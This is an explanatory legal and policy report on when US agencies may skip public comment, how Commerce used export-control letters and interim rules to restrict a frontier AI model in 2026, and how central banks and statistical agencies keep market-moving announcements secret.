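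The Ninth Circuit has been just as demanding about predictions of a rush to the border. In 2018 the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice barred asylum for anyone who entered in violation of a presidential proclamation. They skipped public comment, arguing that delay would cause harm because migrants would hurry across before the rule took effect. Quimbee's summary of the case, *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump*, mentions a Washington Post article among the government's support. The court rejected the argument for lack of evidence, and did so again in 2021. It reasoned that advance notice of a rule will "likely often, or even always" cause a temporary rise in whatever the rule restricts, so agencies could nearly always skip comment if that were enough.

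The price rulings are therefore a risky precedent for an agency. They came from a court that Congress created for economic controls and abolished in 1992, and the D.C. Circuit treated them as special cases. To be safe, an agency would have to show that people could act before the rule took effect, and that there was good reason to expect them to do significant damage.

### When there is no time

The leading security case arose from the September 11, 2001 attacks. In January 2003, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued rules without first taking public comment. Under these rules, the FAA would automatically suspend any pilot whom the TSA named as a security threat. Two Saudi pilots who lost their American certificates sued, arguing that the rules were not urgent because the FAA could already revoke a certificate immediately.

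In *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that the agencies had good cause to skip notice and comment. They could already choose to act against dangerous pilots, but the new rules made action automatic. The agencies had written that comment could delay such action and that the rules were needed to prevent "a possible imminent hazard" to aircraft and people. The court found this explanation sufficient, together with a sworn declaration from a senior TSA official about the continuing threat.

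By then 16 months had passed since the attacks, and the FAA had already revoked these two pilots' certificates once, the previous August. The court did not count the delay against the agencies in its discussion of good cause. It also had another reason to uphold the rules, since Congress had by then written automatic suspension into law and striking them down would have achieved little. The decision in *Jifry* may also have been influenced by the period after the attacks, and an agency that had spent 16 months studying a dangerous AI model would be unwise to rely on it.

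EPA tried to use the exception to help the engine maker Navistar. In 2001 EPA had ordered makers of heavy diesel engines to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 95% by 2010. Most of them spent hundreds of millions of dollars and complied. Navistar chose a different technology, which didn't meet the standard, and kept selling engines by using saved emission credits. In October 2011 it told EPA that the credits would run out the next year. In January 2012 EPA issued an interim rule, without taking public comment, that let manufacturers sell non-compliant engines for a penalty of $1,919 each. Navistar's competitors sued.

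The D.C. Circuit found no threat to the environment, safety or national security, and no emergency except for Navistar's finances. In an earlier case it contrasted with this one, an entire industry and its customers were in danger. The court also held that an agency cannot skip comment just because a rule is temporary or because it plans to issue a proper final rule later. Seven months after Navistar's warning, the company still had credits, so the deadline was less firm than EPA had suggested. Three months after the ruling, EPA took account of comments and issued a final rule with higher penalties, according to a later D.C. Circuit decision (2013). The comments may not have led to the increase, but the comment process gave competitors an opportunity to argue for it.

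The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had a stronger case for an emergency but didn't document it. It runs a fund that captions phone calls for people with hearing loss. One provider, Sorenson, was giving its phones away with the captions switched on, and costs rose sharply. In January 2013 the FCC restricted both practices without first taking public comment, warning that there "could be insufficient funds" to meet the fund's needs. According to a commissioner who partly dissented, the fund had $128 million for the year and had spent $70 million in the first six months.

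In *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit called the FCC's possible funding shortfall "hardly a crisis." It found that the FCC had not established when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or whether the agency had reasonable alternatives, such as raising contributions or borrowing temporarily. The court also refused to defer to the agency on whether good cause existed, though it still defers to reasonable findings of fact.

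Delay can defeat an agency's claim of emergency because it suggests that there was time for comments, though it was not why EPA or the FCC lost. The Congressional Research Service cites decisions that held delays of six to eight months, and in one case two years, against agencies. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted that the health department had taken two months to prepare an emergency rule on COVID-19. Recent, countable harm makes the strongest case. The Ninth Circuit, for example, let the FAA issue helicopter safety rules without taking public comments after seven fatal accidents in nine months.

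### How often agencies skip notice, and what follows

Agencies use the exception much more often than these defeats suggest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied rules issued from 2003 to 2010. Agencies published no proposal for about 35% of major rules, those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, and 44% of the rest. Among the rules issued without a proposal, agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major ones and 61% of the others, or about 27% of all rules in each group. Agencies issue 3,000 to 4,000 rules a year, so that would be roughly a thousand claims of good cause annually, while judges have examined the exception in only dozens of cases. Some of the thousand also rested on other exceptions, and many were probably routine.

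The government has since encouraged wider use of the exception. In April 2025 President Trump directed agency heads to invoke good cause when repealing regulations they considered unlawful. This use is legally doubtful, because the D.C. Circuit held in 1982 that whether a regulation is defective is a question worth public comment.

An agency that skips advance comment often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and invites comments afterwards. Such rules made up about 15% of major rules in the period the GAO studied. The Administrative Conference has long recommended that agencies invoking good cause ask for comments afterwards, but in 1983 it advised against making the exception stricter.

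However, interim rules tend to stay in force. The GAO found that agencies did not respond to comments on about a third of their major interim final rules. An analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank, found that agencies never replaced 69% of interim final rules under President Obama and 82% in the first Trump administration, figures the Congressional Research Service cites. A bill in the last Congress would have ended such a rule after 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary process, an approach broadly in line with the Conference's proposals. The APA itself has no such limit.

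An agency that issues an interim rule without notice can improve its legal position a great deal by taking comments and issuing a final rule before a court decides. In *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules that had begun as interim ones. It treated the later request for comments as equivalent to an earlier one and any technical violation as harmless. It also rejected some lower courts' test of whether the agency had really kept an open mind. In *Mack Trucks*, a forthcoming final rule had not excused an interim one, but in *Little Sisters* the agencies had already issued the final rules.

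Two other Supreme Court decisions would affect a new case. *Loper Bright* (2024) requires judges to interpret statutes independently, so they would decide for themselves what "good cause" means and defer to the agency mainly on facts and policy. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Court compared the APA's test for harmless mistakes to the one in ordinary civil cases. An agency might use that comparison to defend a rule issued without comment, but lower courts have rarely excused a complete failure to take comments as harmless.

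### A pause on a class of frontier models

Suppose the Commerce Department issues a rule under a statute that has no export-control exemption. The rule covers every model that scores above a set level on a test of hacking ability. For 60 days, while government testers examine these models, no company may release a new one, publish its weights or keep serving an existing one. The rule takes effect immediately, and the department takes public comments afterward.

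The argument that notice would cause harm is strongest for publishing weights. Publication is quick and irreversible, so it is much more like raising a price than building a pipeline. But an official who only asserted that developers would rush to publish might fail, as FERC did. The department would have a stronger case if it named a developer that had finished such a model and planned to publish it within weeks, and documented how quickly people had copied earlier open-weight models. It would not need to predict a general rush, because a single release would defeat the rule.

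The argument for skipping notice is weaker for hosted models, because the government can still shut them off after a comment period. The Ninth Circuit would probably want to know how much more copying through distillation a warning would cause, and the published figures don't establish that. The department would therefore have to argue mainly that there is an emergency.

| What the department has to establish | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
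|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and new | Government tests in which these models succeed at attacks that models already on the market cannot carry out | A competitor's report on one model, or a statement that such models "could" be dangerous |
| There is no time for comment | Attacks already under way, or a release due before a short comment period could end | A general worry with no date attached |
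| Milder steps would not work | Reasons why tighter safeguards, closed sign-ups or a two-week comment period would fail | No discussion of alternatives |
| The department acted quickly | A rule within days or weeks of the test results | A rule based on results that officials had held for six months |
| The rule fits the evidence | A threshold drawn from the tests | A threshold that also catches models nobody tested |
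| The reasons came with the rule | A published summary, with classified details for the judge | An explanation first offered in court |

Citing national security would help the Commerce Department, but it would still need evidence. In *Jifry*, the judges privately read the classified reports on the two pilots before accepting that the men were security risks. Commerce could offer a court the same arrangement, so secrecy would be a weak reason for giving the court no evidence.

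The publicly known record behind the June order would probably not have supported a general rule. The government moved fast enough, within about a day of Amazon's report. But the report covered only one product's safeguards, so it was weak evidence about other developers' models, and the letter offered little explanation. Anthropic's later tests on less capable models would have hurt the government's case because they bear directly on whether the danger was new. The department's best chance of defending a rule would have been a written NSA comparison of Fable 5 with other models, if one existed.

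Even with good cause to skip comment, the department could give existing business customers time to comply, such as two weeks. That would fit the looser test for shortening the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. Ending the pause would be easier than starting it, because the 30-day wait does not apply to a rule that relieves a restriction. To lift the pause before its 60 days were up, the department would still need to take comments or have good cause to skip them, unless the original rule had set conditions for ending it early.

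A final ruling would probably come too late to matter to companies under a 60-day pause. The *Mack Trucks* court expedited the case and still ruled more than four months after the date of the rule. In *Sorenson*, the ruling took nearly 17 months. In the gasoline case, Consumers Union won a declaration that the rule had been invalid, but the courts denied it restitution. Developers and customers who lost money during an unlawful pause might also win their case and get nothing back. To get protection during the pause, they would have to ask a court for emergency relief in the first days, when the department's published reasons might be the only evidence they could challenge.

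## Export-control letters and interim final rules

The Commerce Department did not need good cause for its June order, because Congress has exempted export controls from nearly all of the APA. Officials can restrict a product on the day they decide to, so they choose how much warning to give. Since 2022 they have given companies anywhere from no warning to four months.

### Why an export control can take effect at once

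Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts the department's export-control work from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review, apart from some penalty cases. The department must therefore offer a hearing before it fines a company for breaking a control, but not before it imposes the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) routinely cites this exemption. In its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), for example, it claimed exemption from advance notice, public participation and any "delay in effective date".

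Congress did not exempt BIS from the APA's section on publication, so BIS still generally has to publish a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before enforcing it against anyone who has not heard of it directly. The administration also has to tell two congressional committees about proposed changes to the export regulations in advance, and explain them. A letter to one company avoids both duties, because the company hears directly and the regulations don't change.

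An earlier export statute had the same exemption as Section 4821, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* also records Congress's intent that, as far as practicable, agencies should propose new controls and take comments before the controls took effect. Section 4821 has no such statement.

### A private letter, step by step

The process behind an "is informed" letter is short.

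1. Officials identify a risk that falls under Part 744 of the export regulations, which deals with dangerous uses and users, such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. Many of its sections have a paragraph that lets BIS inform a company of a new licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) aligned the wording of several of these paragraphs.
2. BIS or its parent department approves the letter. Other departments need not agree.
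3. The company receives the letter and is bound from that moment. Several sections let BIS give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days, but section 744.22, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in June, has no such provision.
4. The company stops the listed exports or applies for a licence. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement is close to a ban.
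5. BIS eventually withdraws the letter or replaces it with a public rule. It has no deadline for doing either.

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the second step at a House hearing in July 2026. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the June order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so a request to resume exports may face more scrutiny inside the government than the order that stopped them.

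Export-control letters usually have a narrower target than the June letter. According to Just Security, they typically restrict sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese companies. A chipmaker that receives one can check its orders for those companies.

### An interim final rule, step by step

An interim final rule involves more of the government before the text becomes public. BIS drafts it, the White House budget office reviews it if it is significant, and the two committees hear about it. BIS then releases the text, often a few days before it appears in the Federal Register. The rule takes effect on the date BIS has chosen, and companies comment afterwards.

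The budget office's review gives the public a vague early warning because the office lists the rules it has received. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reported one such entry on June 5, a week before the order against Anthropic. The entry gave a title and a legal basis but not the terms, which is enough to alert lawyers and lobbyists but probably too little to help anyone evade the rule.

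Companies cannot count on their comments having any effect. In November 2026, when BIS extended the suspension of its September 2025 rule on affiliates, it said it had not considered the comments on that rule and would do so in a later rulemaking.

At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. When a Republican asked about writing more rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point, since letters are faster than rules, but a rule at least warns the target's competitors, who may be selling the same thing.

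### Eight actions and their dates

The dates of the letters below come mainly from the companies' securities filings.

| Action | Companies learned | Took effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to Nvidia and AMD on AI chips | Aug 26, 2022 (Nvidia) | At once | Partial permissions within a week |
| First broad chip rule | Oct 7, 2022 | Oct 7, 12 and 21, 2022 | Temporary licence until April 2023 |
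| Wider chip rules | Oct 17, 2023 | Nov 17, 2023, but Oct 23 for Nvidia's main data-centre chips | Still the basis of current chip controls |
| AI diffusion rule | Jan 13, 2025 | Jan 13, with compliance due May 15, 2025 | BIS dropped it on May 13 |
| Letter to Nvidia on the H20 chip | April 9, 2025 | At once | Officials promised licences in July |
| Letters on chip-design software | Late May 2025 | At once | Withdrawn July 2, 2025 |
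| Affiliates rule | Sept 29, 2025 | At once | Suspended from Nov 10, 2025 to Jan 10, 2027 |
| Remote-access rule | Nov 16, 2026 | Nov 19, 2026 | 90 days for existing data centres |

Letters that take effect immediately have tended to be too broad. The August 2022 letter required Nvidia to get a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips, then the leading chips for training AI models, to China or Russia. It also covered Nvidia's own work in China to develop the H100 and its support for American customers. Within a week the government authorised both, along with shipping through Nvidia's Hong Kong facility for a year. In June 2026 Commerce similarly cut off Anthropic's own foreign engineers from Mythos 5, then restored their access two weeks later. A few hours' consultation with each company would probably have revealed these problems.

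The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the 2022 letters into a general rule six weeks later, on October 7 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It released the rule before anyone outside the government had commented on it. Restrictions on some chip-making equipment took effect the day of its release, limits on Americans helping advanced Chinese chip factories five days later, and controls on chips and supercomputers after two weeks.

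In the 2023 case, a letter overrode the announced effective date. Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, to stay within the 2022 limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that BIS tightened those limits in October 2023, effective November 17. Six days after the announcement, before the rule had appeared in the Federal Register, the government told Nvidia that the new limits already applied to its main data-centre chips. A month's warning had given Nvidia, which had valuable stock and eager buyers, a reason to ship quickly, and officials seem to have realised this late.

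BIS gave companies far more time to comply with the AI diffusion rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some closed AI models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule formally took effect on January 13, 2025, most compliance was due on May 15, and security duties for approved data centres would follow in January 2026. A new administration took office a week after the announcement, and industry and allied governments protested. Two days before the compliance date, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

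That spared companies the cost of a system the government no longer wanted, but it left the rule on the books. Companies need clear notice when a restriction ends as well as when it begins. BIS had used the rule to move an older licence requirement for chips to another part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether that requirement still applied. BIS said it did, and Holland & Knight (2026) was still explaining that answer in June 2026. BIS did not formally remove most of the diffusion rule until November.

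Nvidia bore the most visible cost of an immediate letter in April 2025, when the government required a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had built the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with the 2023 limits, so it had few other places to sell its stock and took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. Officials told Nvidia they were acting because of the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In late May they sent letters telling the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China, then withdrew them about five weeks later during trade talks with Beijing.

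The affiliates rule had the most confusing timetable. From September 29, 2025, the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, also covered any company at least half owned by listed firms, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. From that day, exporters had to know who owned their customers. BIS offered only a limited temporary licence. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* notes that many businesses could not easily get ownership information.

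A month later the administration agreed with China to suspend the rule. ArentFox Schiff (2025) points out that the news came from the Treasury Secretary in a television interview on October 30, followed by a White House fact sheet, and not from BIS. The rule stayed in force until November 10, so exporters had to obey it for eleven days after learning that it would be suspended. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. BIS filed a two-month extension on the afternoon of Thursday, November 5, for publication the following Monday, which gave exporters who had to prepare for the rule's return one working day's notice that it had been postponed. The rule will return after January 10, 2027 unless BIS acts again.

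The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the most useful precedent for AI because BIS treated new and existing business differently. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It took effect three days after BIS filed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Whether they meet that deadline depends partly on how fast officials process their applications.

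### How agencies soften an immediate start

Agencies have several ways to let some activity continue after a restriction takes effect. When officials know which activity is dangerous, these work better than delaying the restriction for everyone.

The simplest option is an exemption for goods in transit, which lets shipments already on their way arrive under the old rules. The remote-access rule allows 30 days for qualifying shipments. The exemption avoids stranding cargo and gives little help to evaders, because they cannot add goods to a shipment after it has left.

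Staged dates let the most urgent part of a rule take effect first. They help only if the early parts don't depend on preparations for the later ones. Companies also learn the whole plan on the first day, so they can act before the later parts take effect. Between October 7 and October 21, 2022, for example, a buyer could still legally take delivery of some chips that it would soon be unable to get.

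A temporary general licence permits a category of transactions for a limited time without requiring companies to apply. BIS issued one within days of putting the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its blacklist in May 2019. The licence let American suppliers keep existing networks and phones working and share information about security flaws, but did not cover new products. It initially lasted 90 days, but BIS repeatedly extended it, until August 2020. The licence helped rural American phone companies that used Huawei equipment, though the extensions made each deadline less believable.

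The Treasury Department similarly uses wind-down licences in sanctions. In April 2018 it froze the American assets of the Russian aluminium company Rusal and barred Americans from dealing with it. The same day, it gave them about two months to complete or end existing contracts. Any payment owed to Rusal had to go into a blocked account, so customers could leave in an orderly way without enriching it. The Treasury repeatedly extended the deadline before lifting the sanctions in January 2019.

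The Treasury has also given notice before restricting hosted software. In June 2024 it announced a ban on supplying certain cloud-based business and design software to Russia, effective September 12, three months later. The danger was much less urgent than a cyberattack, so the case doesn't establish how much notice AI developers should get. But it shows that a government can announce in advance that a foreign market will lose an online service.

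### The legal basis of the June letter

Lutnick cited two provisions in June, according to Harvard Law Review. Each supports part of what he did, and both leave gaps.

The legal basis for the private letter is Section 744.22 of the export regulations. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in about ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials must find a risk involving those countries, but they don't have to show what a foreign intelligence service would do with the item. Lutnick applied the restriction to every foreign person in the world, and four members of Congress asked him for the factual basis.

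Commerce can answer that Anthropic did not know who its users were. If the company could not tell a Brazilian student from a Chinese intelligence officer using a Brazilian account, any foreign account carried some risk of diversion. This argument is reasonable for anonymous subscribers but much weaker for the British government's testers and Anthropic's own engineers, whose identities the company knew.

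Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 better supports the worldwide reach. It tells Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It also allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that a licence is required, which is what Lutnick did. But section 4817 first calls for the government to identify these technologies through an interagency process that includes notice and comment. The APA exemption does not remove that duty, because the duty comes from the 2018 Act itself.

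The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had completed this process before the letter, and Kessler's testimony suggests that it had not. The department's best reply is that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comments, especially when the model is already online. That reply is harder to defend because the statute provides for controls on technology that the government has already identified. BIS had also sent the White House a rule based on section 4817 eight days before the order, so it was using the ordinary route at the same time. The published description is too general to tell whether that rule covered AI models.

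### Whether using a model remotely is an "export"

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein says the government might be controlling the model's weights, its answers, or any access to it.

Export controls apply most easily to model weights, because the weights are the technology itself and a foreign engineer who can open the file has received it. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would restrict only some of the company's staff.

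The models' answers could also count as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might fit that definition. Anthropic clearly releases the answers, since they go to users, but most are about spreadsheets, essays and ordinary code. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models by name, without mentioning answers or identifying any controlled item the answers would help to make.

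The remaining reading, and the one the order needed, is that access to the model counts as an export. The deemed-export rule covers only a release of "technology" or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, although an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. A user of Fable 5 sees less of the model than a person with object code sees of a program.

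BIS had taken the same view of online services for years. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014. It also advised several companies that they were not exporting software if foreign users could run it on an American server but not download it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the regulations already covered it.

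Commerce's strongest argument concerns what users can take away from a model. Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) that the controls have always reached intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist to govern. Distillation strengthens this argument, because a lab that copies part of a model's ability comes closer to receiving technology than someone using an online spreadsheet does. An attacker who gets a working exploit from one answer has also received something useful. Officials may reasonably hesitate to wait for a perfect legal fit when nobody can take back a capability that has spread. Hoefer takes this argument seriously in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026).

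The distillation argument does not justify the full scope of the order. It supports limits on bulk querying, or on accounts that look like fronts for a rival lab, but a single question from a tourist in California does not transfer the model. Under the regulations in force in June, Commerce probably had authority over the weights and perhaps over some dangerous answers, but not over all use by foreigners. Lutnick did not concede this. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his partial exemption of June 26, in which he still described staff access as involving "deemed exports". He used similar language when he withdrew the controls four days later.

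The November remote-access rule gives the theory little support. BIS regulated remote use by controlling chip shipments to data centres, and its stated penalty for existing centres is tighter limits on future exports. It did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. Controlling shipments cannot reach Anthropic's servers in the United States, because no chip leaves the country. In the same rule, BIS deleted the only entry for AI model weights on its control list. The entry came from the diffusion rule and BIS was not enforcing it, but without it the department has no published control on frontier models. To use export law against another model, officials will have to send a letter or write a new rule.

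BIS could issue a new rule, effective on the day of publication, that redefines "release" to include access to specified models and sets a public threshold. It would still be unclear whether the 2018 Act allows so broad a definition, but developers would at least know what the government was claiming.

### What carries over to hosted models

A chip export letter that takes effect immediately stops only future deliveries, so Chinese customers who already had H20s kept using them after April 9, 2025. With a hosted model, every answer is a new delivery, so the June letter took away something customers were already relying on. The long record of immediate chip letters is therefore a good precedent for closing a model to new customers overnight, but a poor one for cutting off hospitals and banks with no time to switch.

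The danger of waiting also differs between chips and hosted models, because a buyer keeps a chip permanently while a hosted model's users keep only its answers. Those answers can still be dangerous enough to justify a same-day shutdown, but officials have to make that case from the particular model's abilities rather than from the reasoning used for chips.

Keeping an export-control letter secret matters less for hosted models than for chips. A chipmaker can quietly stop filling an order, while users notice at once when a popular model disappears. Secrecy can still protect the details of a flaw, but it hides the restriction only until the shutdown.

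Most of the measures that soften trade controls have equivalents for restrictions on AI models. Just as trade controls can exempt goods in transit, officials could let running jobs finish, which would take hours. A temporary general licence could give existing business customers a few weeks to move, with a separate allowance for researchers fixing flaws. BIS can issue such a licence on the same day as a letter, without public comment.

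Wind-down licences fit less well. Under sanctions, the listed company is the known danger, so the Treasury can block its money while honest customers finish their business. In June the restricted company was Anthropic, but officials feared unidentified users among its customers. A blanket wind-down period would have let those users continue too. Officials would have to limit it to customers the company can identify, which would leave out most individual subscribers.

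Open-weight models are closest to physical goods, but they pose an additional problem for the government. Software that a developer has already published freely generally falls outside the export regulations, so a developer that rushed out its weights on a day's warning would escape much of the legal authority to restrict them, as well as any practical recall. Of existing export practices, an immediate letter delivered before the files go online fits frontier models best.

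## How finance handles announcements that move markets

Even officials who can legally act at once have to keep a decision from leaking before it takes effect. Central banks and statistical agencies regularly face the same problem, because an interest-rate decision or a jobs report is worth a lot of money to anyone who learns it a few minutes early. They usually publish the time of an announcement well in advance, keep its content secret, and release it to everyone at once. Regulators who can't plan the date, for example because a bank is failing, prepare in secret and act when markets or branches are closed.

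### A public date and a secret decision

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets interest rates through a committee that schedules eight meetings a year and can hold others when needed. The Fed's *Federal Open Market Committee announces its tentative meeting schedule for 2027* (2025) gave the 2027 dates almost 17 months before the first meeting. The December 8–9, 2026 meeting follows the usual routine, on US Eastern time.

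- November 28: a blackout begins. Until it ends, committee members and staff may say little in public, and a parallel rule restricts their personal trading.
- December 9, 2 p.m.: the committee releases its decision in a short statement.
- December 9, 2:30 p.m.: the chair holds a press conference.
- December 10, 11:59 p.m.: the blackout ends.
- December 30, 2 p.m.: the committee publishes the minutes.

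The blackout dates come from the Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods*, and the release times from the Federal Reserve's *December 2026* calendar. Fed officials go quiet on the same schedule before every meeting, so people can't infer anything from their silence.

When an announcement has a fixed date, investors know when to expect news but not what it will be. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that on February 4, 1994, the Fed issued its first post-meeting statement to announce a rate rise that investors had not expected, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day. Later chairs hinted at their next moves so clearly that investors largely anticipated each decision. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, gives fewer hints. His first statement was 132 words long, down from 341 in April, and the S&P 500 share index fell 1.2% that day. Published criteria for restricting frontier models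 serve the same purpose as the hints, because they help companies guess a decision before it is announced.

The Fed can also change its calendar of rate decisions. In October 2026 Warsh announced that the committee would vote on rates at seven meetings in 2027 and six in 2028. The first meeting without a vote will be in October 2027 (Central Banking, *Fed designates October 2027 for its first 'strategy-only' meeting*, 2026), so investors got about a year's warning. Gerlach calls the change modest but thinks that fewer decision days could make each rate change larger and markets more volatile (*Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, 2026).

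The US government releases its most important statistics in much the same way. The rules are in Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which the White House budget office (OMB) revised in its *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). They cover 36 indicators, including the monthly jobs report, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. Agencies must publish each one on a date they have set in advance, which makes it hard for politicians to delay bad news. The directive is also meant to prevent early access to market-moving information, according to the Federal Register (2008). The Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic, has a written procedure for releasing its own statistics, *Economic and Demographic Statistical Product Releases* (2012), but has published nothing comparable for export-control letters.

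The President gets the figures early, through his economic advisers. Other executive-branch staff must wait for a period after the release before commenting on it. *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (Federal Register, 2024) revised that rule. On June 1, 2018, more than an hour before the jobs report came out, President Trump posted that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers. He gave no figure, but traders guessed that he had seen a good one, and bond yields rose before the report confirmed their guess.

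Journalists have also had early access through lock-ups, in which accredited reporters receive the data in a secure room, typically half an hour before release. This gives them time to ask questions and write accurate stories, but they can't send anything out until the official time. *Can information be locked up?* (Bernile, Hu and Tang, 2016) recounts that the Labor Department banned one news organisation over suspected leaks and that the department's inspector general later recommended ending lock-ups. The department stopped holding them in 2020.

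### How often the secret gets out

Bernile and colleagues looked for trading on early information before 126 Fed rate announcements between 1997 and 2013. They studied a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, in effect a bet on the whole US stock market. For the last half-hour before each announcement, they subtracted the volume of trades started by sellers from the volume started by buyers and divided by the total. They then compared the 25 announcements that surprised the market by more than an eighth of a percentage point with the other 101.

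Before the surprises, the share of trading on the side that would soon be profitable was 8.4 to 9.4 percentage points higher than before the other announcements. This imbalance was strongest between 20 and 10 minutes before the release. Estimated profits were between $4.5 million and $210.5 million in total, or roughly $180,000 to $8.4 million per surprise. The range is wide because the low figure comes from counting only the excess of purchases or sales as informed trading, and the high one from assuming that informed traders were on the right side of every trade.

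The study does not identify who traded. Reporters or Fed insiders could have leaked the decisions, or some traders may have been better at forecasting them. But good forecasters would presumably also have traded in the half-hour before the lock-up, when trading was easier, and the study found no sign of that. The study assumes that the Fed's lock-up lasted 30 minutes, as at other agencies, because its authors found no official document on the length.

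They found no informed trading before data on jobs, growth or inflation, which the Labor and Commerce departments released under their own lock-ups. Either those lock-ups worked, or any leaks were too small to show. But a later study of a wider set of releases, *Price Drift Before US Macroeconomic News* (2017), found that prices start moving in the right direction about 30 minutes early, and that this drift makes up about 40% of the total adjustment on average. The drift could also come from a mixture of leaks and skilled forecasting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) describes a forecast built only from public information that could plausibly explain some early trading.

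The best-documented Fed leak happened outside a lock-up. On October 3, 2012, Medley Global Advisors, a firm that sells policy analysis to investors, sent its clients confidential details of the September meeting, a day before the Fed published the minutes. Jeffrey Lacker, the president of the Richmond Fed, resigned in April 2017 after admitting that he had spoken to the firm's analyst and had not told the Fed's first inquiry everything about the call. His role took four and a half years to come out, even though few people had known the information. The Fed handled an accidental leak better in April 2013, when staff mistakenly emailed the minutes to more than 100 outsiders a day early. Once the Fed noticed, it published them at 9 a.m. instead of waiting until 2 p.m.

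More recent cases involve prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* that prosecutors charged a soldier who had allegedly bet $33,000 on the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and ended up with over $400,000. In October, Kalshi, another prediction market, was examining a few small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). By then, Congress and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, were considering tougher rules, as Oyer (2026) reported in *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action*.

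*Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, examined 78,496 long-shot bets on Polymarket from 12,355 accounts. It classed 556 accounts as potential insiders and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military action. These patterns don't prove insider trading, and some of the bettors were probably just lucky. But the group points out that if speculators can spot insider bets as they happen, foreign militaries can too. Similarly, in a market on whether the government will restrict a particular model, bets by officials or engineers with private knowledge would move the public price, and a lab that wanted to copy the model could watch that price.

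### Acting without a schedule

Important company news is rarely scheduled in advance. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq must tell the exchange at least ten minutes before they publish such news during trading hours. Exchange staff can then halt trading in the shares until the news is out and investors have had time to read it. The halt usually lasts less than an hour and applies to everyone, so people who already know the news can't trade with people who don't.

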